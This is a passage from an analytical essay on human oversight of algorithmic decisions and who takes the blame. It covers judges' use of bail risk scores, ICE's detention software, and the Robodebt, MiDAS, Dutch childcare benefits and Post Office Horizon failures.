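| AI | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers who couldn't pass on the blame corrected the expert and the AI about equally. Those who could corrected the expert by only about half as much, but still corrected the AI. They didn't trust the expert more than the AI or think the expert more competent. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that these managers used the expert to share responsibility, and suggest that they expected their superiors to hold a human adviser responsible more readily than a machine. Managers who could pass the blame to an AI corrected it less if they felt comfortable interacting with it.

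The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the expert and the AI narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), the evidence that error rose with the expert was weaker still, and only 23 managers had an expert they could blame. The threat was also mild, since having to write a paragraph is much less serious than facing a public scandal. Some managers may have just wanted to avoid the typing, though Aschauer and colleagues reply that those managers would have left the AI's forecast unchanged too. Software can also shield people from blame. Aschauer and colleagues cite research by Stout and others in which people who expected to have to justify their decisions preferred to let software make travel arrangements for them.

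The head of a welfare agency is in a similar position to these managers. A caseworker's signature on the fraud findings gives the agency head a human to blame, and possibly less reason to ask how often the findings are wrong. An office can give the caseworker the same way to avoid blame by requiring written reasons for overriding a finding but not for agreeing with it. Aschauer and colleagues cite a study by Fildes and Goodwin in which forecasters who had to explain their corrections in writing made fewer and smaller ones.

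The researchers assigned the managers' advisers, so the experiment shows how people use a human they can blame, but not whether they would give up accuracy to have one. A more direct test would let managers choose between an accurate program and a less accurate person, and vary only whether they could blame the person for a failure. If more managers chose the person when they could pass on blame, the wish to do so would explain the difference.

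## How judges and caseworkers behave when a system advises them

The managers in the forecasting experiment faced little consequence beyond having to write a paragraph, but judges and caseworkers can lose an election or a promotion over a real decision. Courts and agencies keep records of thousands of those decisions. These records help estimate d, the extra errors that an overseer introduces, and offer some evidence on whether officials follow advice because it protects them.

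### What judges add when they override an algorithm

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home until the trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and some also give a recommendation to release or detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) measured how well judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did when they overrode these recommendations.

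A simple count of mistakes would have misled the researchers. A judge who releases more people will see more new arrests however well she judges each case, and nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 70% with the lowest scores had been released instead. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants would have behaved if stricter judges had released them.

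On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. These judges added about 24 cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants they released, compared with the 2 extra errors per 1,000 decisions that the overseer introduced in the earlier model. Each added case of misconduct also meant that a defendant who would have caused no trouble stayed in jail, because the comparison kept the number of releases the same.

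The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and they generally treated white and non-white defendants more equally than it would have. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. A court that could identify such judges would have a good reason, apart from blame, to let them override it. But they resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

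The weaker judges also reacted more after hearing a case in which police had arrested a defendant for a serious violent crime while he was awaiting trial. They then detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to an event that gave the judges almost no information about the next defendant. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that fear of blame could produce the same pattern, since a judge risks more blame for a lenient decision when the public is watching for lenient judges.

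### Kentucky's advice on bail

Most courts introduce a risk score and a recommendation at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced the score first, and calculated it the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, using twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a defendant got 7 points for facing a new charge while an earlier case was pending, and 2 for a previous misdemeanour conviction. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

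Within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer employed by the court phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident. The officer could also mention the risk level, but the judge didn't hear the exact score. The judge then decided in a few minutes whether to require money for the defendant's release.

Legislators passed House Bill 463, a state law that took effect in June 2011, to reduce a jail and prison population that had grown quickly over the previous decade. The law advised judges not to require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright calls release without money "lenient bail." The law gave no advice about high-risk defendants and did not change how the scores were calculated. Judges could override the advice by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

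The advice was much more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4, rather than below 14. The legislators had made a policy choice about how many people should have to pay, and they used the existing score to carry it out.

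### Better predictions or a lower cost of error

Albright sets out two theories of why such advice might matter. The usual one is that a recommendation helps only by improving the judge's prediction of what the defendant will do. Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, so on this theory the advice gave them no new information and shouldn't have changed their decisions.

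The rival theory is that a recommendation provides cover. In Albright's model, a judge cares only about damage to her reputation. Money bail may leave a defendant in jail because he can't pay, and lenient bail may be followed by a missed court date or a crime. The judge requires money if

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct

When a released defendant commits misconduct, the consequences for the judge are serious because everyone can see that the lenient decision went wrong. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well.

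Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that requiring money gives the defendant a 50% chance of staying in jail, and that the judge loses 1 unit of reputation if he does. He has a 10% chance of misconduct, and she would lose 8 units if it happened after she had been lenient. Her expected loss is 0.5 units if she requires money and 0.8 if she is lenient, so she requires money. If she can say that she followed the legislature's advice, her loss from misconduct might fall to 4 units. Her expected loss from leniency would then be 0.4, so she would let him go without payment, although she thinks he is just as risky as before. The cover theory therefore predicts more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones.

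### How much the advice changed

Albright tested these predictions on about 131,000 cases. She left out the many minor offences for which the same law had told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of people in jail.

She first used a differences-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. After June 2011, lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. That was an increase of about 50%, since 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group had received lenient bail before the law.

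Albright's other design compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant with a score of 13 is nearly as risky as one with a score of 14, but after the law judges were advised to be lenient only with the first. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail just below the cut-off than just above it. The advice does not explain all of that gap, because the two groups also had different risk labels, and those just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. The same differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points that Albright can attribute to the law, an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who received lenient bail.

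However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional until then, so any judges who had never asked about it got new information in June 2011. Albright estimated how common this was from the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice doesn't. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. She infers that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After subtracting the most that the other 20% could have contributed, she still attributes at least 4.6 of the 6.2 points to the advice itself. She therefore estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%.

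As a further check, she looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had a risk score of zero. A judge already knows that a person with no record and a minor charge is low risk, so the score adds no information. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The evidence is weakest for the period before the law, which covers less than three months, so those estimates are imprecise. The 80% figure also assumes that judges consulted the risk level equally often at both cut-offs. But the gap between the groups opened when the law took effect, and judges treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as before. It seems safe to conclude that the advice changed decisions without improving predictions.

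### Other reasons to follow advice

That conclusion rules out the prediction theory, but it doesn't establish the cover theory, because judges could have followed the advice for other reasons. For example, the advice may have become a default. Judges could depart from it with a couple of words, but people often accept a suggested answer even when rejecting it is easy, particularly if they have only a few minutes for each case. A default would increase lenient bail for the same defendants as cover would, so neither of Albright's designs can distinguish the two explanations.

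The advice may also have changed what judges wanted. Albright cites a theoretical paper by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, in which a recommendation can change a person's preferences as well as their beliefs. In Kentucky the advice came from elected legislators. A judge might have thought the legislators were entitled to decide how many people should have to pay for their release, and followed their advice even if she didn't fear criticism.

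The lowest-risk cases seem to fit a default effect or respect for the legislature better than cover, the protection from embarrassment that a recommendation gives a judge. In Albright's model, the benefit of cover is the chance of misconduct multiplied by how much cover reduces the resulting harm to the judge. It should therefore be smallest for defendants with no record and a minor charge, who are unlikely to embarrass a judge. Yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with a score of zero, compared with 10 for those with a score of 13. Cover could still explain this if many judges had already been close to being lenient with low-risk defendants, but it is a less natural explanation.

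The effects of such policies can also fade quickly. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports that Megan Stevenson's evaluation in Kentucky found that judges' use of risk assessment rose sharply, then fell just as sharply as officials' support for it waned. A judge who wants protection from blame should want it as much in the third month as in the first, but a recommendation that officials no longer promote might protect her less.

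Some direct evidence supports the idea of cover from blame, though it is anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright's explanation that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

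Ozer and colleagues found that the public barely changes how much it blames a judge who follows an algorithm, so the protection from blame that an algorithm offers may be mostly imaginary. Albright's model could still hold, because its judges respond to the blame they expect, even if they overestimate it. The Kentucky advice also came from legislators, whom people may find easier to blame than the computer scientists and criminal justice experts in Ozer and colleagues' vignette. A more direct test would compare judges who face an election soon with judges who don't, since only the first group would urgently need protection from blame.

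### Judges who choose when to mention the score

Esthappan, a sociologist, interviewed 27 judges about their reasons between July 2022 and July 2023. The judges worked in four large American criminal courts, and he spent 50 hours observing one of those courts. Hearings most often lasted about five minutes. The judges described pressure to get through their cases quickly, to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and to avoid a scandal. In two of the courts they had to stand for re-election.

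Several judges feared the press in particular. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local paper, against making any decision that might get them into the next day's edition. Another judge said her worst nightmare was setting a low bond for someone who then hurt a person. No judge described a comparable fear of keeping a harmless defendant in jail, and Esthappan found no similar public process for holding judges to account when they did. This supports Albright's assumption that judges face far worse consequences for lenient mistakes than for harsh ones.

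A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall came close to saying that he used the score as cover. He said he sometimes used it "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up and the score was low, he could say that the score and the statute guided his decision. Other judges opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions that day. When the score was inconvenient, they said "despite" the score and gave their own view of the case.

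Judges also had better reasons for disregarding a score. Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old found with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score was based on a long criminal history. She detained a low-scoring defendant because he had used a high-capacity magazine, which the tool didn't count. Judge Brown said he looked for the reasons behind a high score, but found the score most useful when he had no time to read the file. A judge who relies on a score because she has no time to read the file is close to being a nominal overseer, even though judges have far more authority than most caseworkers.

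Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively, mainly to justify punitive decisions. Judge Hall instead used a low score to defend a lenient decision, and the Kentucky judges may have used the legislature's advice the same way. Both uses make sense if judges mention a score when it supports their decision and leave it out when it doesn't. In that case, a judge's agreement with the algorithm doesn't show that it influenced her, because she may have decided first and then cited the score.

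These are judges' own accounts of their behaviour, and Esthappan didn't measure how the scores affected decisions. He interviewed 44% of the judges assigned to such hearings in the four courts, and those who agreed to talk may differ from the others. But judges seem to have little reason to falsely admit to using a score as an excuse, so accounts like Judge Hall's probably understate how often it happens.

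Some judges make little use of scores. Albright cites Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of Pennsylvania judges who largely ignored a tool that predicted reoffending. Esthappan describes earlier research on a courtroom in a southern county, where judges effectively ignored the scores because they saw them as a way of monitoring judges and a threat to their professional skills. These judges may have given up very little protection, since a judge can hardly defend herself with a score that few people outside the court know about, and her critics can't use it against her either.

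### When the software stopped recommending release

Independent judges can ignore a tool with little risk to their jobs, but officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), who decide whether to detain people during their immigration cases, answer to supervisors. An officer asks the person up to 178 questions, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Software then classifies the person's risk of absconding and danger to the public and makes a recommendation, which officers and supervisors affirm or override.

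Over time ICE removed the lenient options from its software. The New York Civil Liberties Union published a court declaration (NYCLU, 2020) in which an analyst of ICE's data concluded that the software could no longer recommend bond after around February 2015. From June 2017 it could no longer recommend release either, which left only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE made referrals much rarer at the same time, and the software began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

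In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), the legal scholar David Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the June 2017 change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode the recommendation to detain only slightly more often than before, even though the software now made it for many more people. When officers did order a release against the recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

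Before the change, officers overrode the recommendation to release well over half the time but almost never overrode the recommendation to detain. They seem to have needed the software's support to release someone but not to detain someone. They may have wanted cover in case a person they released committed a crime and embarrassed them, a risk they didn't face with people they detained. Obedience is another possible explanation. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain why they hardly ever overrode the recommendation to detain, and that ICE had in effect changed its policy by changing its software.

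His result is less clean than Albright's because ICE changed how the software scored the risk of absconding on the same day, so Hausman can't separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of the missing recommendation. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention (2020)* reports that officers began to depart from the software's advice in February 2017, shortly after President Trump's inauguration, and argues that this led to the June revision. Koulish (2019), in *The Human Factor*, similarly found that officers' preferences explained changes to the software between 2012 and 2016. However, a shift that began in February wouldn't by itself explain the sudden drop in releases in June. Officers' attitudes probably shaped the software, and the revised software then stopped many of the releases that officers were still ordering.

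### What an override rate can show

ICE still rarely released people when the software recommended detention. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports on a 2024 audit by an independent inspector general. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the software recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3%. Hausman also gives override rates for judges in criminal courts, who are much freer to disagree with recommendations.

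| Who decided | Overrode lenient advice | Overrode harsh advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judges deciding on release before trial | 12% | Over half |
| Judges deciding on diversion, an alternative to prison | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |
| ICE in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years | Not reported | 3% |

A low override rate doesn't prove that an overseer is nominal. An overseer who read every file carefully would rarely disagree with a very accurate program, and the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues overrode often and mostly made things worse. But the earlier ICE figures make accuracy an unlikely explanation for how rarely officers overrode recommendations to detain. The same officers rejected most recommendations to release, so they could disagree with the software when disagreement meant detention. When the software recommended detention, they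 were close to being nominal overseers. They could order a release, but supervisors were ready to reverse it.

After ICE removed the release option, a spokesperson still told Vice that final custody decisions "are always made by ICE deportation officers". The statement was true on paper, and it resembles the Austrian employment service's defence of its algorithm as a second opinion. It also shifted attention from the people who had changed the software to the officers who used it. Nobody inside ICE had clear responsibility for the software. According to HSToday, the office that oversaw the risk assessments disbanded in January 2017, and ICE never gave that job to another office.

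The auditors sampled 266 cases in which ICE had released someone against the software's recommendation, and found that officers and supervisors hadn't sufficiently justified the release in 190. In *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, the inspector general recommended a formal policy on how officers should document their reasons, "especially when deviating" from the recommendation.

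Written reasons would help with answerability, because a forum can't question a decision that nobody explained. But requiring more explanation when an officer disagrees with the recommendation makes it easier to agree. Hausman cites research by Jonathan Mummolo showing that New York police officers stopped fewer people once they had to fill in more paperwork for each stop. The inspector general's policy could reduce releases in the same way. It could also give the 327,724 people whom ICE detained in line with the recommendation less explanation than the people it released, although the detainees are the ones who need a reason they can challenge.

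## Who was punished after four public systems failed

Inquiry reports and court judgments record who lost a job, a court case or their liberty after a real failure, whereas experiments can show only whom people would blame for an imaginary one. Four public systems failed badly enough to leave such a record. In Australia and Michigan, agencies used software to claim money from benefit recipients who often owed nothing. The Dutch tax authority used risk scores to decide which parents to investigate over childcare benefits. The British Post Office prosecuted its branch managers for losses that existed only in its accounting software.

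### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for reclaiming overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how it came about. According to the overview of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), before Robodebt the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients declared with tax records and picked out the 20,000 or so files a year that looked most suspicious. A compliance officer then checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

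From 2015 the department dropped most of these steps and instead wrote to recipients, telling them to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the total in the tax records, the department divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first ten fortnights of a year, then earned nothing in the other sixteen, when she claimed benefits and truthfully declared no income. Averaging her income over the year would give A$500 a fortnight. If the rules cut her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight (a hypothetical rate), she would appear to have been overpaid A$200 in each of those sixteen fortnights, or A$3,200 in total. The department could then add a 10% penalty, on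 the assumption that she had failed to report a change in her income.

In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. It had reason to expect something like this, because only about 40% of the people in its 2015 pilots had made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people could no longer get payslips because their employers had closed. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. The prime minister's office gives a higher count, "more than 500,000 victims", in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

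Compliance officers worked most closely with these debts but could change very little. The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to send recipients back to the website. One officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to her supervisor in early 2016 that officers had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. She said they were being asked "to commit a fraudulent act", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings went unheeded. Taylor had found the error, as an overseer is supposed to, but had no authority to correct it.

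Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because its members held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum that questioned and judged the department, but the consequences affected only the individual cases.

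Officials also had protection from blame, but it came from lawyers rather than software. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. After newspapers reported wrong debts and a young man's suicide, the department obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. It gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, but at first withheld the earlier warning. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers then cited his report against their critics. The government did not stop basing debts solely on averaging until November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser said that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

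### Few penalties for Robodebt's officials

The royal commission obtained many explanations that recipients had never received. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, including ministers and heads of departments. Sanctions were harder to impose. The Australian Public Service Commission set up a taskforce to examine 16 current and former officials. ACOSS, the national body for welfare organisations, reports that the reviewers found 97 breaches of the public service code by 12 people. Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches, but the commissioner could not sanction them because they had left the public service. They have to disclose the findings only if they seek further work with the government. SBS, a public broadcaster, reports that four serving officials received sanctions.

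The timing therefore favoured people who had already left. The royal commission referred people for disciplinary inquiry only if they could still face a penalty, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*. The commission also recommended changing the law so that former officials and agency heads could be formally declared to have broken the code.

The royal commission separately referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (March 2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging when he knew it would. Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a reply.

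Neither official faces prosecution. Both made important admissions that established what they had done, but the law bars prosecutors from using what people say in the watchdog's investigations. The watchdog concluded that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The ban on using such answers encourages people to answer questions they might otherwise refuse, but it means a society that wants both an explanation and a punishment may have to choose which to seek first.

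The watchdog cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison. Morrison had approved the proposal as minister for social services and later became prime minister. In February 2015 he had signed a document saying the scheme would need new legislation, but the submission that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said it wouldn't. According to Canberra Daily, the royal commission had referred him for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the watchdog instead attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). ACOSS (2026) said the outcome would be devastating for the scheme's victims.

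Taxpayers bore the cost of Robodebt's failure. The government paid out A$112 million in 2022 to settle a first class action, and the claimants' lawyers later appealed. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement with a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

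Some human involvement came back while the scheme was still running, because the online system worked so poorly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The department hired them to manage the workload and continued income averaging. None of the royal commission's 57 recommendations would require an official to approve each debt. The commission asked for a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of automated decisions, published rules that outside experts can check, and an official body to audit such systems. It also wanted managers to consult frontline staff and respond to what they report, which might have helped Taylor.

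### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency removed human oversight more completely. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with information from employers. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could spread a claimant's earnings evenly across a period and treat a mismatch with what she had declared as a sign of dishonesty. The agency then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked because she had found work. If she didn't answer in time, the agency could find her guilty of fraud without any employee reviewing the case.

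Fraud carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. The agency took the money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some learned of the accusation only when the money disappeared. Until the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015, its staff could do nothing about a finding before it went out. Once it had gone out, they could help only claimants who managed to reach them and knew what to dispute.

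The agency later reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings and reversed about 93%. It had falsely accused roughly 40,000 people in all. It also reviewed findings in which an employee had some part, and about half of those were wrong. The two groups probably contained different kinds of cases, so the gap in error rates doesn't measure exactly what the employees contributed. But it fits the view that people can remove more errors when they have the facts than when they mostly confirm the software's result.

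Officials faced light sanctions. The state moved the agency's director to another post in January 2017. The agency refunded about $21 million, and claimants sued for harm that refunds couldn't repair, such as bankruptcies and ruined credit. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state settled the case for $20 million later that year. Taxpayers also paid for the settlement, and no trial established which officials were to blame.

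Michigan brought people back into the decision with a law passed at the end of 2016. It forbids the agency to find fraud from a computer-identified discrepancy alone, and requires an employee to examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion, although it can't guarantee that the employee will have enough time. The reason for the change was accuracy, since a mismatch between two records can't show that someone meant to deceive.

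### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score the risk of error or fraud in parents' applications for childcare allowance. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to a 2021 Amnesty International investigation, they weren't told why an application had received a high score.

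The worst harm came next, because the authority read the law to mean that a parent who had made a small mistake, or couldn't prove she had paid all of her share of the fees, lost the whole allowance for the year. A family might have to repay tens of thousands of euros because of a few hundred. If the authority decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused her an affordable repayment plan. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

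The officials who reviewed the files could ask for more documents and stop payments, but they had no accepted way to recover only the part that a family owed. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld the strict rule that families had to repay everything. A careful official who noticed that a score was misleading could have closed the file, but one who found a missing receipt was expected to recover the full amount. More time would have helped officials avoid errors caused by misleading scores, but it would not have made the rule less harsh.

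As in Australia, an employee had objected. In a 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers didn't act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. In December 2024 she joined the government as the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage.

Political blame reached higher than in any of the other cases. Ministers, including the prime minister, Mark Rutte, answered questions at public hearings of a parliamentary committee. In December 2020 the committee concluded that the state had done parents an unprecedented injustice, and it criticised the cabinet, parliament and the courts. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. A junior finance minister had already resigned in 2019, and the leader of the Labour Party, a former minister for social affairs, had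 stepped down as leader the day before the cabinet resigned.

These were consequences in Bovens's sense, but they were much more severe for some people than for others. An election was due two months later, and the cabinet stayed on as a caretaker. Rutte's party won the most seats, and he remained prime minister until 2024. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case, partly because the tax authority, as an arm of the state, had immunity. The data protection regulator fined the authority 2.75 million euros over its use of nationality, which only moved public money within the state. The state has offered each recognised victim at least 30,000 euros, and the full cost of redress runs to billions.

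The authority stopped using the risk model, and parliament gave officials more room to take hardship into account. In effect, officials gained the power to make proportionate decisions, which they had lacked. Nobody could present bringing back human reviewers as the remedy, because the authority had always had them.

### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The company now called Fujitsu built it. At the end of each accounting period, the software compared the cash and stock a branch should have had with what the manager declared. Errors in Horizon could show a shortfall when nothing was missing.

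Most branch managers, known as subpostmasters, ran their branches as independent contractors, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. They had to settle a shortfall or accept it as a debt before they could move to the next accounting period, and Horizon gave them no way to record that they disputed it. They could phone a helpline, but staff often told them no one else had the problem. They couldn't see the data that would have shown an error, and the Post Office long denied that Fujitsu's engineers could alter branch accounts remotely.

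Some managers emptied their savings or borrowed from relatives to cover the losses. Others signed accounts they knew didn't balance, because they couldn't pay and feared losing their branch. Prosecutors used those signatures as evidence of false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself brought most of these prosecutions, and some of those convicted went to prison. English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which helped the prosecution because a manager with no access to the system could hardly supply that evidence.

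The Post Office received warnings too. In 2013 a barrister advised it that an important Fujitsu witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office didn't pass this on to everyone it had convicted, and in 2015 it ended the work of the independent accountants it had hired to investigate Horizon.

The managers sued, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Post Office settled with 555 claimants for 57.75 million pounds, most of which went to legal costs. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more by law in 2024. A public inquiry, which had questioned the Post Office's former leaders, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation and concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves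 because of what happened to them.

By the summer of 2025, the government had paid out more than 1 billion pounds, and Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost a state honour. Police were investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, but said they didn't expect to seek charges until the inquiry had finished reporting. By then, some of the managers had waited more than 20 years for the courts to clear their names.

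The Post Office stopped bringing its own prosecutions in 2015 but kept using Horizon. No one proposed a human overseer as the solution, because the managers had needed a way to challenge the figures and someone obliged to investigate them.

### The four cases compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system did** | Averaged income to calculate debts | Produced fraud findings from mismatched records and unanswered questions | Scored applications for officials to examine | Showed false shortfalls in branch accounts |
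| **People harmed** | About 381,000 refunded; a government count of over 500,000 victims | About 40,000 | More than 40,000 parents | About 10,000 eligible for compensation; more than 900 convicted |
| **Who stood closest** | Compliance officers | No one, for fully automated findings | Officials who examined high-scoring files | Branch managers |
| **What they could change** | Could warn managers but not stop averaging | Nothing before a finding went out | Could clear a file but not soften the recovery rule | Could pay, or phone a helpline |
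| **Who explained** | Ministers and officials, to a royal commission | The agency, to courts and legislators | Ministers and officials, to parliament | Post Office and Fujitsu staff, to courts and an inquiry |
| **Who faced sanctions** | Four serving officials | The director, who moved to another post | The cabinet, which resigned | Branch managers; later, the former chief executive lost an honour |
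| **Who paid compensation** | The national government | The state | The national government | Mainly the national government |
| **Did human checks return?** | Temporary staff, because the online system failed | Yes, by law, because a mismatch doesn't prove fraud | Officials had never left; they gained more discretion | No; the Post Office stopped prosecuting |

### Which cases fit the moral crumple zone

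Of the four systems, Horizon best fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The managers had almost no control over the software, yet some went to prison for its errors while the Post Office went on defending it. They were users who had to sign for Horizon's figures, not overseers employed to check them, but a user can take the blame as an overseer can if her name is on the result. Their contracts also made them pay for the financial loss. Vicarious liability limits how much of a loss an agency can pass on to a caseworker, but an organisation that relies on contractors may escape that limit.

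But Horizon doesn't fit Elish's account of when crumple zones form. She expected them right after a dramatic accident, whereas Horizon's harm, like that of the Therac-25, came to light slowly. The managers were still blamed, unlike the radiation technicians. The apparent victim may explain the difference. An overdose injured a patient, which gave investigators a reason to look at the machine. A shortfall looked like theft from the Post Office, so the person closest to the money became the suspect.

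Nothing comparable happened to caseworkers in the three benefits cases. The agencies first blamed claimants, who had little control and had to disprove debts or fraud they hadn't committed. The claimants weren't a crumple zone shielding someone else, since the systems' purpose was to accuse them. When the errors became public, attention moved to the agencies and their leaders. The Australian and Michigan agencies could hardly blame overseers they had removed. The Dutch authority had reviewers it could have blamed, but blame went mainly to ministers and institutions.

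The three benefits cases suggest that s, the overseer's share of the leaders' loss in the earlier model, is close to zero when a benefits system fails over several years, well below the 0.6 in the example. The errors she prevents would then have to cover the cost of her post, and Robodebt suggests that they could. The average refund was about A$1,960, or around 1,000 pounds. Some recipients may have owed part of that money, but the figure leaves out their distress. At 1,000 pounds an error, an officer on the example's 60,000-pound salary would cover her pay by stopping 60 wrong debts a year. A compliance officer who could read the files and phone employers might well do that.

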